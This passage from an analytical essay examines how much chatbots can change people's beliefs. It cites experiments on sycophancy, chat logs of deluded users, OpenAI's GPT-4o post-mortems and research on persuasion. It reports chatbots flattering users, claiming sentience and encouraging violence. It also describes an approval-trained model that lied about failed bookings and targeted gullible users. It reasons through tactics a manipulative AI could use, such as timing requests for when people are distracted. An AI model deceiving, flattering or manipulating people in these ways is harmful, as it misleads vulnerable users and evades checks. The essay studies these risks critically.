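The ordinary chatbot was statistically equivalent to the one instructed to confirm people's guesses. A fifth group used a chatbot instructed to make people feel clever and correct. The researchers took those instructions from an experiment by Rathje and colleagues on agreeing and disagreeing chatbots. In that group, 11.8% found the rule, so the openly flattering chatbot did no more harm than the ordinary one, and possibly less.

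The experiment is good evidence that default behaviour can keep people from the truth. However, that behaviour raised confidence by only 5 to 10 points out of 100, whereas confidence fell by 57 points among people who saw random triples (about a sixth of whom never gave a final rating). The confirming chatbots mostly shielded people from evidence that would have shaken their confidence, so the size of their influence depends on what they replaced. They may have had little effect compared with no further examples, but they had a large effect compared with an unbiased source. A chatbot that replaced Priya's sceptical colleagues would also have a large effect.

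The puzzle took about five minutes, and nobody had anything at stake. Beliefs about one's own genius or one's partner might be harder to shift, or they might be easier to shift because there is no clear way to test them.

### The chat logs of deluded users

To study large changes, we have to look at people who have already been harmed. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected the chat logs of 19 users. Some came through a support group, and some had already told their stories to journalists. As far as the researchers could tell, most of the users talked mainly to GPT-4o. The logs hold 391,562 messages, too many to read, so the team used a Gemini model to label each one for 28 features, such as whether the user voiced a delusion or the chatbot claimed to be sentient. On a hand-checked sample, the model's labels matched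 the human majority 78% of the time.

One of these users repeatedly engaged in sexual roleplay with a chatbot and wanted to preserve its personality despite the developer's safeguards. The user asked for a ritual message that would do this, and the chatbot wrote one. The user pasted the message into one conversation after another, revising it along the way, until the chatbot claimed that it had caused "emergent behavior" and that the user had "built a symbolic consciousness scaffolding". The attachment and the request for a ritual came from the user, but the chatbot wrote the text and told the user it had worked. This claim was hard to check because the user was relying on the chatbot for evidence about itself.

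In a more dangerous case, a man believed that an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend, and he threatened to kill people who worked there. The chatbot suggested that he first try to bring her back and, if he still wanted revenge, take it with her beside him. The man made the threat himself, but the chatbot accepted the belief behind it and added a plan. Across the logs, Moore and colleagues found 82 messages with violent thoughts. The chatbots discouraged violence after about a sixth of these messages and encouraged it after a third, though the encouragement figure is 17% in one passage of the paper. One of the 19 users died by suicide while messaging a chatbot.

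The researchers found signs of sycophancy in most chatbot messages. They put the share at more than 70% in one part of the paper and more than 80% in another. Both figures are probably too high, because they count every message in which the chatbot summed up what the user had said. Good therapists do this too, and such messages made up over a third of the total. The 37.5% of messages that attributed grand significance to users or their ideas are better evidence of sycophancy. In one of them, the chatbot told a user that an idea was the kind of thing that becomes "multi-billion-dollar IP".

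It is hard to tell whether the user or the chatbot led. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. The chatbot seems to have mirrored the user's interest and added a claim that the user may not have asked for. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026), which appears to use the same logs, tried to separate the two influences by testing how delusional content in one message predicted delusional content in later ones. Users had a strong but brief effect on the chatbot. The chatbot's effect on users lasted longer, and its effect on its own later messages was the strongest of all.

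On this account, a user starts a delusional spiral and the chatbot sustains it. Chandra and colleagues found in a simulation that this can happen. But one message can predict another without causing it. If a user is becoming manic over several weeks, his messages will grow stranger whatever the chatbot writes, and earlier exchanges will still predict later ones.

The chatbot's half of the loop is easier to test, because researchers can replay a conversation to a different model. *DelusionEval* (2026) did this with 677 conversation histories from 18 users who had been through delusional spirals, and found that current chatbots still show many of the behaviors that mark these conversations. OpenAI claims some progress, and The Star's *How OpenAI is making ChatGPT safer space for mental health conversations* (2025) reports that experts found 39 to 52% fewer undesired replies from a new version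 of GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. Both results concern what chatbots write. A replayed conversation has no live user, so it cannot show whether a better reply would have brought the person back to reality.

All the logs come from people who became deluded, because the researchers left out any logs that showed no sign of delusion. Without logs from equally heavy users who stayed well, we can't tell whether the same praise and talk of sentience usually do no harm.

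### Counting cases among millions of users

The companies that run chatbots can search far more conversations. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that 0.07% of its users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. That is about 560,000 of more than 800 million people, according to the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*. About 0.15%, or 1.2 million, have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025) adds that a similar share show heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot, and that OpenAI considers all these conversations extremely rare and hard to measure.

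These are counts of people in distress, who may well have turned to a chatbot because of it. A weekly figure also doesn't show how many people are affected over a year. The total is 560,000 if the same users show signs of psychosis or mania every week, and 29 million if they are different each week.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), from Anthropic and elsewhere, looked for something closer to influence. They had Claude models classify 1.5 million conversations that people held with Claude during one week in December 2025. The models rated 0.076% of conversations as having severe potential to distort reality, for instance because Claude confirmed a delusion about a government plot. The researchers counted the harm as actual only if the user gave some sign of having adopted the false belief or acted on it, which happened in 0.048% of conversations, or about 720.

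Claude most often distorted reality by agreeing with the user, and it rarely made things up. The distortions were most often about what another person thought or felt, as when Tom complains about his partner. Users mostly sought the agreement themselves and then built on it. Some ended relationships, lost money or confronted the people they suspected, and most kept their beliefs.

A smaller group, 0.018% of conversations or about 270, included people who acted on Claude's words and regretted it. Typically they sent a partner, a relative or an ex a message that Claude had drafted, then wrote things like "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition". These cases are mild compared with a delusion, but the users' own wishes don't fully explain them. The users had asked for help with a relationship, and by their own account the help led to an outcome they did not want. No one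 intended that outcome, but it is at least a hint that a chatbot can do more than speed up what people had already chosen to do.

Sharma and colleagues think their counts of actual harm are probably too low, because few people return to a chatbot to report that its advice went wrong. But as a measure of causal influence, the counts could also be too high, because the researchers saw each conversation by itself and knew nothing of the user's earlier life. A woman who already believed her neighbours were spying on her, and then thanked Claude for confirming it, could look just like a woman who got the idea from Claude.

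### The base-rate objection

Many people have psychotic episodes whether or not they use chatbots. If hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, the logs will include many episodes that the chatbots did nothing to cause. Before chatbots existed, the same people might have believed they were hearing secret messages on the radio.

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander's post *In Search Of AI Psychosis* describes a survey of 4,156 readers of his blog, Astral Codex Ten, who agreed to take part before they knew the subject. To estimate how common AI psychosis is, he asked whether they, their family, their co-workers or their 100 closest friends had shown signs of it. He assumed that each reader knew about 150 such people, for a total of 623,400. Readers reported 77 cases among them, or about 1 in 8,000. Alexander rounded this to 1 in 10,000 and treated it as a yearly rate, since chatbots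 had been popular for only about a year.

Because the method sounds crude, he tested it by asking the same readers how many people close to them were called Michael or had an identical twin. The answers came out near the true rates. But reporting a case of AI psychosis takes more judgement than reporting a friend's name. The reader had to decide that a friend was psychotic and that a chatbot was involved, and readers who had followed the news stories may have been quick to connect the two.

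Of the 60 cases with a clear enough description, 19 involved people with an existing psychotic illness and another 19 involved people with a major risk factor, such as drug use or an obsession with conspiracy theories. In 16 cases the person had only picked up odd ideas. The other 6 people had become fully psychotic with no earlier warning sign that the reader mentioned. Alexander based his stricter estimate of 1 in 100,000 a year on these 6 cases.

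A history of illness doesn't rule out the chatbot as a cause, though. Keith Sakata, a psychiatrist in San Francisco, has treated 12 inpatients who had been using chatbots obsessively before their episodes, many of them with existing risk factors. In Slow Boring's *Chatbots may not be causing psychosis, but they're probably making it worse*, he says that AI "isn't causing psychosis" but speeds it up and makes it more severe. He then compares chatbots to cigarettes, which raise the risk of lung cancer without giving it to every smoker. But cigarettes do cause lung cancer, so if chatbots are like them, some vulnerable people became ill who would have stayed well without a chatbot, and the lower bound should include their illness. If a chatbot only made an existing episode worse, the bound should include only the worsening.

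A simple sum shows why counting cases can't settle the matter:

episodes among users = episodes that would have happened anyway + episodes that chatbots caused

Suppose, purely for illustration, that 3 in 10,000 people would have a first psychotic episode in a given year without chatbots. That would be 240,000 episodes among 800 million users. If chatbots raised the risk by a tenth, they would cause 24,000 more, for a total of 264,000. But we would count the same total if chatbots caused no episodes and the natural rate among their users were 3.3 in 10,000. To tell these two cases apart, we would need to know the natural rate among chatbot users to within a few per cent.

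The same calculation is also a reason not to be complacent. Alexander's strict rate, applied to 800 million people, gives 8,000 cases a year. Even if chatbots caused all of them, they would add only about 3% to the assumed background, an increase that might well go unnoticed in national statistics.

Comparing groups could give an answer. The simplest comparison is between heavy users and non-users, but lonely or unwell people may be more inclined to talk to a chatbot all night, so heavy users would probably have more episodes anyway. Comparing admissions before and after a company withdrew a very sycophantic model would be more informative, if nothing else changed at the same time. The best test would be a trial in which a company randomly gave some users a less sycophantic version of the same chatbot and compared how many people in each group became ill. At the assumed rate, researchers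 would need about 5.5 million people in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% difference, and only a few companies have that many users. Researchers would also have to take the diagnoses from medical records, because people may tell a less agreeable chatbot less about their delusions.

### Where this leaves the first premise

The experiments establish the first premise for small changes. Ordinary adults randomly assigned to a few minutes of agreement were surer of themselves and less inclined to apologise than those assigned to criticism. There was no neutral comparison, so we can't say exactly how much of the difference sycophancy produced. A firm lower bound for an ordinary person after one conversation is therefore at most about one point on a seven-point scale.

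The delusions, broken relationships and deaths are far larger changes, but they are rare, they mostly follow long use, and the evidence that chatbots caused them comes from individual cases. It would be surprising if sycophancy had contributed nothing, since the chatbots in the logs kept agreeing in the same way for months. If even one case is genuine, the largest change in S is very high. But that change would be in one user, who may have been among the most susceptible of hundreds of millions, and we still wouldn't know how much of it to subtract for what she would have come to believe anyway.

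## How much room is left above accidental influence

The stronger conclusion, that deliberate influence could go far beyond anything seen so far, assumes that the accidental cases reflect a weak effort. That is unclear for GPT-4o, because its developers had worked hard to make people like it.

### What OpenAI selected for

OpenAI published two post-mortems of the April 2025 update to GPT-4o. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the model's sycophancy to too much attention to short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published three days later, describes how OpenAI trains a new version on good sample answers, then uses reinforcement learning with several reward signals that score each answer for qualities such as correctness, safety and how much users like it. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons.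 OpenAI believes that this and other changes, including some to the chatbot's memory, together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Each change had looked like an improvement by itself.

A small change in weighting can be enough. Suppose that a correction scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.3 on thumbs, while an endorsement of the user's mistake scores 0.5 and 0.9. If the main signal counts for 80% of the reward, the correction wins by 0.70 to 0.58. If it counts for 60%, the endorsement wins by 0.66 to 0.60. (The figures are invented. In neither post-mortem did OpenAI disclose how many ratings it used or how heavily it weighted them.)

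OpenAI also selected among finished versions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that engineers made many candidates and kept the handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. They then ran an A/B test, giving different versions to different groups of users and comparing the results. Users preferred the answers of a version called HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH felt off, but the company released it anyway.

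OpenAI's hidden instructions to the model, reprinted in the online supplement to If Anyone Builds It, pushed in the same direction. At launch, OpenAI instructed the model to mirror the user's "vibe" and tone. Three days later, after complaints, OpenAI replaced this with an instruction to be direct and avoid flattery.

The influence was untargeted only in the sense that, as far as these accounts show, nobody at OpenAI wanted a user to believe that he had broken mathematics. But the company did select for approval, and it checked whether people came back. In an October 2026 lawsuit, reported in Tom's Guide's *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?*, Arizona's attorney general makes the more serious allegation that OpenAI concealed features that made ChatGPT sycophantic in order to keep people, including children, on the platform. Even if she is right, OpenAI was trying to increase the time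 people spent with the chatbot, not to instil any particular belief.

The strength of the selection is hard to estimate. The A/B test alone contributed little, since choosing one version out of, say, eight takes only as much information as three yes-or-no answers. The thumbs signal may have contributed much more, because the ratings could come from a product's 500 million weekly users.

The public reaction suggests that plain flattery was close to its limit. The people in the A/B test had liked HH, but within days of the release ChatGPT's most vocal users were mocking it. One asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot replied that it had potential. More praise would probably have won over fewer of those users. A manipulator, however, can use methods other than flattery.

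### The models that followed

OpenAI went back to a version from late March that was also sycophantic, as its chief executive, Sam Altman, more or less admitted. The company then trained its next model to be less sycophantic by scoring answers for sycophancy and using the score as a reward signal, according to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). On a fixed set of test conversations, the score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main version of GPT-5. In early tests on real traffic, the rate of sycophantic answers fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users.

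Commercial pressure worked against making the model safer. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. The company also let customers choose a friendlier personality. According to Fortune (2026), about 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o every day when the company announced that it would retire the model for good in February 2026, and some of them protested again.

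Outside researchers have also found improvement, according to *Wall Street Journal* reporting relayed in Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*. A team from the City University of New York and King's College London found GPT-5.2 much safer than GPT-4o, and the non-profit laboratory Transluce found GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to reinforce possible delusions or encourage unhealthy dependence. But less flattery does not guarantee better treatment of a vulnerable user. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI updated the model behind free ChatGPT to make it briefer and less flattering. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports that the new version made more factual errors than the version from three weeks earlier, and that its score on OpenAI's mental-health test fell from 51.7 to 48.7.

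The largest accidental effects available for setting a lower bound therefore probably date from 2025, and ChatGPT's current default models are less sycophantic than GPT-4o, the model that produced those effects. A model can certainly have more influence than today's models do, because GPT-4o did, and a developer who wanted to restore that influence would know roughly which weights to change. It is harder to say whether a model could have much more influence than GPT-4o.

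### What approval alone can teach

Months before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when a chatbot is trained on users' approval. Other language models played the users and rated the replies. In each round, the researchers labelled the best-liked conversations thumbs-up and the worst-liked thumbs-down, then trained the chatbot to reply more as it had in the best-liked ones and less as it had in the worst-liked. They used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which needs only a good or bad label for each conversation, whereas ordinary RLHF needs two answers to compare. The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training that behaved well in almost every setting before this training.

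Within a few rounds, the chatbot was behaving badly. It encouraged users who badly wanted to take drugs or steal, and it agreed with users' political views, however extreme. When its booking tool failed, it either told users the booking had gone through or tried to talk them out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to see New York in such weather. When users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, it left out the drawbacks. The simulated users who went ahead enjoyed themselves and rated the rest of the conversation higher.

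In two of these cases, the chatbot did more than agree with users. It steered travellers away from bookings they wanted to make, and it pushed undecided users towards the action that would please them later. Nobody had given it either outcome as a target. Training for approval can therefore teach a system to steer people when a particular action leads to approval. However, the researchers had designed the users' reactions, and they concede that the set-up with the undecided users was unrealistic.

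In another version of the drugs-and-theft conversations, 98% of the simulated users rewarded sound advice and only 2% rewarded encouragement. A short background text hinted at which users were gullible or relied too heavily on the chatbot. The trained model encouraged harmful behaviour in the 2%, even when the text did not describe them as gullible, and gave everyone else sound advice. It scored no worse on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity than it had before training.

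This matters for premise 4, under which a goal-directed system has the advantage of choosing whom it influences. Here, a system rewarded only for approval had learned to pick out susceptible people. If commercial chatbots have learned anything similar, the figures for accidental influence already include part of that advantage.

The safeguards that Williams and colleagues tried helped only partly. Mixing in safety data made little difference, even when it supplied three-quarters of the training examples. A second model that vetoed harmful conversations worked better. In the booking task, however, the chatbot stopped lying and learned to discourage the trip instead, which is harder to detect.

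In a study by Wen and colleagues from around the same time, which Williams and colleagues cite, training on human feedback taught models to convince human evaluators that wrong answers to factual and programming questions were right. The GPT-4o update then showed that training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings could make a commercial chatbot more sycophantic, although OpenAI did not report whether the chatbot treated susceptible users differently. Researchers have since trained models to persuade on purpose and measured the gains, which is a more direct way to find out how far deliberate influence can exceed accidental influence.

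### How much of it training has already used

Consider 100 possible replies to the same user. They differ in how much she will like them and in how far they will move her towards some target. A developer who picks the best-liked reply also gets some persuasion, to the extent that the two go together. If both follow a bell curve, the average gain is

gain from selecting for approval ≈ r × 2.5 standard deviations

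where r is the correlation between being liked and moving her towards the target. A standard deviation is the typical amount by which replies differ in persuasiveness. The 2.5 is how far the best of 100 random draws lies above the average, so it is also the gain from selecting for the target directly.

| Correlation (r) | Gain from selecting for approval | Gain from selecting for the target |
|---|---|---|
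| 0.9 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 2.5 |
| −0.3 | −0.8 | 2.5 |

People who think accidental influence is already close to the maximum are picturing something like the first row. Their view is plausible if the target is something the user would be glad to hear. When Priya wonders whether to patent her theory, the reply she likes best is probably also close to the one most likely to make her file for a patent.

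The opposing reading relies on the lower rows. Approval doesn't favour any particular belief, so the correlation should be near zero for a target picked at random and may be negative for an unwelcome one. Years of training for approval would then have done nothing to help a chatbot get the fake invoice paid, and all of the room above accidental influence would be unused. That room could still be small. If replies typically differ by only half a percentage point in the chance that Priya approves the invoice, the best of 100 raises that chance by just over one point.

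The calculation also leaves out replies that the model would never produce, since this sort of training can only reinforce replies it does produce. Users usually give a thumbs-up to a single answer, so the signal doesn't reward a plan that takes a month to work. Williams and colleagues tried training over as many as ten steps, but the process was unstable and didn't significantly increase harm compared with training over one or two. They attribute this to their method and expect better methods to make manipulation more effective. If they are right, most of the untried strategies involve persuasion over a long period, and the accidental cases provide very little evidence of how well those strategies would work.

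The opposing reading seems stronger for targets that a user would resist, but sycophancy may already produce much of the possible influence towards targets she would welcome.

### Reasons to expect a ceiling

Some strategies may be untried because they wouldn't work. The economist Bryan Caplan is confident that no intelligence, however great, could compose ten words that would make him kill himself. Intelligence can't always make up for a lack of means. A chess program far better than any human would still lose to a mediocre player if it had only half its pieces. A chatbot confined to conversation can only send words and learn from the user's replies, which may not give it enough information to predict what she will do. Human behaviour may also be like the weather, where tiny differences soon ruin a forecast.

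People also persuade one another by offering something in return. An employer can offer a salary, and a car dealer can offer a ride in a nice car. A chatbot with no money or body can offer mainly attention, praise and useful advice. Sycophantic chatbots already give plenty of attention and praise, so a manipulator can't make the offer much more attractive by giving more of them.

The listener can also leave. Ruth can close the laptop if a chatbot nags her, but if she forgets to send her mother flowers, she will still have to face her mother's sadness the next time they meet. Being able to leave limits a manipulator more than a flatterer, because people rarely leave a conversation over being agreed with. But Ruth becomes less free to leave once she believes that the chatbot is conscious and fond of her, because leaving then feels like hurting someone.

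Charismatic leaders are weak evidence of how far persuasion can go, because there are few of them and they had a lot of luck. Rasputin gained influence over the Russian imperial couple largely because they believed he could heal their haemophiliac son, and stronger-willed people murdered him. Carl Jung thought that Hitler voiced what was already in his followers' minds, in which case someone else might have taken his place. If such leaders owed their influence mostly to circumstances, a machine could not reproduce it at will by copying their speeches.

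Attempts to find a general technique for manipulating people have been disappointing. The psychologist B. F. Skinner expected behavioural science to make control over populations as strong as Hitler's widespread, but it didn't. Hypnosis works best on suggestible people who are ready for it, and hypnotists generally can't get their subjects to harm themselves or others. Manipulation may be like selling cars, which is easy when the customer wants one and close to impossible otherwise.

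These are good reasons to doubt that any chatbot could make anyone do anything. They are much weaker reasons to doubt that a chatbot could be more persuasive than GPT-4o, for example as persuasive as an outstanding salesman who talks with each customer every day for a month. The limit on chatbot influence could be far above what has happened by accident, even if it falls short of mind control.

### Time, memory and numbers

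Caplan's ten-word example favours the sceptic, since some people talk to chatbots for hours every day. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 people for a month, and those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. MIT Media Lab cautions that this is only a correlation. But sycophantic chatbots had just as much time with their users. Longer contact can give both sycophantic and deliberately manipulative chatbots more influence, and it widens the gap between them only if the deliberate ones use the time better.

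Memory and personal data should favour the goal-directed system more clearly. A chatbot needs little beyond Priya's last message to agree with her, but leading her towards an invoice requires information about what she will accept next, whom she trusts at work and when she is tired. Chatbots are getting more of this information. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) describes an update to ChatGPT's default model that increased personalisation and could give OpenAI more access to people's lives.

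There is little evidence about how much this helps. OpenAI said memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy* (2025) lists as an open question whether companies have measured a link between longer memory and more extreme or unsafe answers. Sceptics can add that advertisers and political campaigns already divide the public into types. If a hundred or so types capture most of the differences in how people respond, treating each person as unique would add little.

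A machine also gets far more attempts than any human persuader. Suppose one script gets 1% of people to take some step and another gets 1.2%. A preacher or salesman would never notice the difference, but a system that tried each script on about 43,000 people would have an 80% chance of detecting it. Testing 100 scripts at that scale would take 4.3 million people, or about 0.5% of the more than 900 million who use ChatGPT each week. Repeated rounds of such tests could find methods that no individual has had enough conversations to discover.

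Reaching many people also weakens the argument from luck. Charismatic leaders may succeed only when circumstances favour them, but a system in touch with millions of people can look for places where circumstances are already favourable. It still can't create many openings of the same kind, since a country can have only one dictator at a time. And tests on millions of strangers identify what works on average, which may be little help with one particular official.

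## Why people resist those who seem to want something

The imitation step assumes that a sentence works equally well whether or not the speaker has a goal. Psychologists who study persuasion have good reasons to doubt this, because people try to work out what a speaker wants and listen differently once they think they know. A chatbot that agrees with everything shows them few signs of a motive. On this view, sycophantic chatbots are influential partly because they don't seem to want anything, and a system with a goal would lose that advantage as soon as people noticed the goal.

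### Working out what the speaker wants

The marketing researchers Marian Friestad and Peter Wright published the best-known account of this resistance, the persuasion knowledge model, in 1994. Through years of advertisements and sales pitches, people learn what persuaders tend to want, which tactics they use and how to deal with them. When something makes people notice a tactic, they draw on this knowledge and interpret the persuader's words differently. A shopper who thinks an assistant is being friendly takes "that coat suits you" as an opinion about the coat. If she remembers that he works on commission, she takes the remark as a sales tactic and stops counting it as evidence, even though he may have meant it. Bayesian models of communication treat this kind of discounting as a reasonable inference.

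The model also implies that people resist only when something prompts them to think about motives and they know enough to recognise the tactic. Most adults have had decades of practice with salespeople and only a few years with chatbots. Their resistance to a scheming chatbot may therefore be weak now and grow as stories about such chatbots spread.

Reactance can make a message backfire. Jack Brehm proposed in 1966 that when people feel someone is threatening their freedom to act or think as they like, they try to restore it, often by doing the opposite of what that person wants. Suppose Ruth would approve an odd-looking invoice 10% of the time if nobody mentioned it, and 30% of the time if a trusted colleague recommended it. If she discounts a recommendation because she distrusts its source, the chance goes back to 10%. If she resents being pushed, it might drop to 5%, which is lower than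 if the manipulator had said nothing.

Even mild disagreement from a chatbot can provoke some resistance. Sun and Wang (2026), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, had 224 Americans discuss self-driving cars for about six minutes with chatbots based on GPT-4o. Some chatbots took the participant's side, while others kept presenting both sides, mentioning arguments the participant had not made but not trying to change anyone's mind. Participants whose chatbot presented both sides reported more irritation and a stronger urge to look for flaws in what it said (2.75 against 2.09 on the combined measure).

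### What a warning does

In forewarning experiments, researchers warn some people that a message is about to challenge their views, let everyone hear it, and then compare opinions. In the 1970s, Richard Petty and John Cacioppo asked students to write down their thoughts while they waited for the message, and those who had been warned were already arguing against it.

Wood and Quinn (2003), in *Forewarned and Forearmed*, combined the results of many such experiments. They measured the effect of a warning in standard deviations, where a negative number means the warned group was less persuaded.

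| Experiments | Number | Effect of the warning |
|---|---|---|
| All those in the main comparison | 17 | −0.38 |
| Topic that mattered to the listener right away | 6 | −0.92 |
| Topic that mattered much less | 6 | −0.01 |
| Listener distracted between warning and message | 3 | +0.20 (could be chance) |
| Warning only that the speaker meant to persuade | 5 | −0.45 |
| Warning only of the topic and the speaker's position | 7 | −0.42 |

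An effect of −0.38 means that the average warned person was less persuaded than about 65% of the people who had no warning. On topics that mattered to the listener, the figure was about 82%. Most of the experiments that varied the stakes were about proposed university rules, such as a compulsory set of final exams. The researchers told some students that the rule would take effect immediately and others that it was years away. A warning made the first group resist persuasion more but hardly affected the second.

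This works against anyone who wants a fake invoice paid. Priya, Tom and Ruth could all lose their jobs over it, so they would have good reason to think hard about a recommendation they had grounds to suspect.

But resisting persuasion takes effort. When the researchers gave people puzzles or another unrelated task after the warning, the warning no longer made them more resistant. A goal-directed system that can choose when to persuade Ruth could therefore wait until the end of the quarter, when she has 40 invoices to get through. Extra time to prepare helped people resist, but mainly on topics they already cared about.

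On average, people who had been warned still moved slightly toward the speaker's position. In seven experiments, people who received both the warning and the message ended up 0.21 standard deviations closer to that position than people who received neither. Adding this to the average reduction from warnings suggests that the message alone would have moved people by about 0.59, so the warning removed nearly two-thirds of its effect. This estimate is rough because the two averages come from different sets of experiments. When Wood and Quinn allowed for differences between experiments, they could no longer rule out that the true value of the 0.21 effect was zero.

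Reactance does not explain these results very well. If people were mainly defending their freedom, a warning that someone meant to persuade them should have provoked more resistance than a warning that gave only the topic and the speaker's position, but the two had nearly the same effect. Wood and Quinn concluded that a warning works by turning people's thoughts against the message. A single sentence from an experimenter is mild pressure, though, and reactance could still matter when a chatbot asks for the same thing every evening.

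People warned that someone would try to persuade them sometimes moved towards the speaker's position before the message came. In experiments that measured opinions at that point, the average shift was 0.37 standard deviations, and 0.71 when people expected an expert. If the researchers then cancelled the message, the shift largely vanished. Wood and Quinn suggest that people didn't want to look gullible, so they moved early and could tell themselves that nobody had persuaded them. This early agreement didn't mean the message would work, since people who had expected an expert resisted it about as much as people who had expected someone like themselves.

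All the experiments in the main comparison used messages that people disagreed with. Four others warned people about a message that supported their side but took a more extreme position. Those warnings had no detectable effect on opinions, at least before the message arrived. People seem to prepare to resist when they expect their views to be challenged, and a sycophantic chatbot rarely challenges them.

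### Checking the claim as well as the speaker

Suspicion of motives is one part of a broader defence that Dan Sperber and colleagues described in "Epistemic Vigilance" (2010). People get most of what they know from others, which exposes them to mistakes and lies. If listening usually did people more harm than good, they would do better to stop, and communication would break down. Sperber and his colleagues argue that communication has survived because people filter what they hear by considering whether the source is competent and well-meaning, and whether the claim fits what they already believe.

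A manipulator who hides his goal gets past only the check on the source. An invoice from a company nobody in the firm has dealt with looks odd no matter who recommends paying it, and a careful person would look the company up. To get past the check on content, the manipulator also needs a story that fits what the victim knows about her own firm.

Hugo Mercier, one of Sperber's co-authors, goes further in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), arguing that propaganda and advertising mostly fail when they contradict what people already think, and that even people who accept wild rumours seldom act as if they were true. In 2016 a rumour spread that a pizzeria in Washington was the centre of a child-abuse ring. One believer turned up with a rifle, but most did nothing, and some only left the restaurant a one-star review. If chatbot-induced beliefs are usually like that, a manipulator could change people's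 beliefs a lot and still have very little control over what they do.

A chatbot that agrees with someone easily passes both of these checks. If it shares Priya's opinion about gravity, it can't conflict with her beliefs on that point, and it will seem competent to her because she thinks the opinion is right. People are therefore least vigilant when a chatbot is sycophantic, and the accidental cases show what happens to people who mostly weren't using their defences.

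The chat logs of deluded users are still a problem for this theory. If people check claims against their existing beliefs, these users should have balked at the claim that they had brought a machine to life. One possible explanation is that their beliefs changed gradually, and they compared each new claim with what they had already accepted. Someone who accepted on Monday that the chatbot has moods would find it easier to believe on Friday that it has a soul. If so, checking claims against existing beliefs would protect people better from a sudden demand for money than from one introduced gradually.

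### How people judge agreeing and disagreeing chatbots

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, compared the two kinds of chatbot directly in three experiments with 3,285 people. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o in the first experiment. The researchers instructed one version of the model to validate the participant's views on gun control and another to question them and open the participant up to other perspectives. A third version discussed gun control without special instructions. A control group talked to the chatbot about owning cats and dogs, a neutral comparison that Cheng and colleagues' experiments on quarrels lacked.

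The second experiment used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. Conversations with the agreeing chatbots made people's views more extreme and more certain, while the disagreeing chatbots made them less so. People preferred the agreeing chatbots and chose to use them when they could. They also saw the agreeing chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeing ones as highly biased.

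Both kinds of chatbot were following instructions about how to treat the participant's opinion, and the agreeing ones were, if anything, more one-sided. Participants apparently took disagreement as a sign of bias. This fits the view that people relax when they hear their own opinions, and suggests that they are poor at telling which chatbots have hidden instructions.

Participants thought the chatbots that disagreed with them were highly biased, but still came away with milder and less certain views. This is strong evidence against the idea that suspicion protects people completely. However, it is easy to concede a little certainty about gun control, and nobody asked the participants to act on their changed views.

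In the third experiment, 1,183 people talked to GPT-5, Claude or Gemini, and the researchers separated facts from validation. Some of the agreeing chatbots supplied facts on the participant's side, while others only told the participant how right they were. One-sided facts accounted for most of the change in views, and validation accounted for most of the enjoyment. So a manipulator might not need much flattery. Facts that favour his goal would do more of the work, and he could keep just enough praise to make the conversation pleasant. (The three experiments were still a preprint, without peer review, when Hedrih wrote about them in January 2026.)

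### Flattery with a visible purpose

In *Ingratiation* (1964), Edward E. Jones described the flatterer's dilemma. The more someone needs a favour, the more reason he has to flatter, and the more likely the other person is to see the motive. In one experiment Jones discussed, women heard an evaluator's opinion of them. Praise made them like her more, but the effect was much smaller if they knew she wanted them to volunteer for her own study.

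Being liked is also only part of what a manipulator needs. Randall Gordon's 1996 review of 69 studies found that ingratiation made people better liked but did not necessarily get them the rewards they wanted. For example, a boss might enjoy an employee's compliments and still promote someone else.

Jones's dilemma applies only partly to chatbots. Du and colleagues note that human flattery usually happens within a clear relationship, such as adviser and politician or salesperson and customer, where both sides know what the flatterer stands to gain. A chatbot has no career or place in a hierarchy, and the user may treat it as an assistant one minute and a confidant the next. Du and colleagues also cite experiments in which people enjoyed a computer's flattery and rated the computer more highly for it, even though they recognised that the praise was insincere or inaccurate.

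Some requests would remove this protection. If Ruth's chatbot says it needs her money to stay alive, it plainly has something to gain, and she may start to doubt its earlier affection. A request on behalf of someone else, or one that seems to serve Ruth's own interests, would make the motive less obvious. Jones's dilemma limits which targets a flattering system can reach and how it can ask, but it doesn't rule out the attempt.

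### When agreement looks suspicious

People sometimes distrust agreement, too. In Sun and Wang's experiment, the chatbots differed in tone as well as stance. Half were warm and full of praise, and half were neutral and professional. Participants then rated how authentic their chatbot seemed, from 1 to 7.

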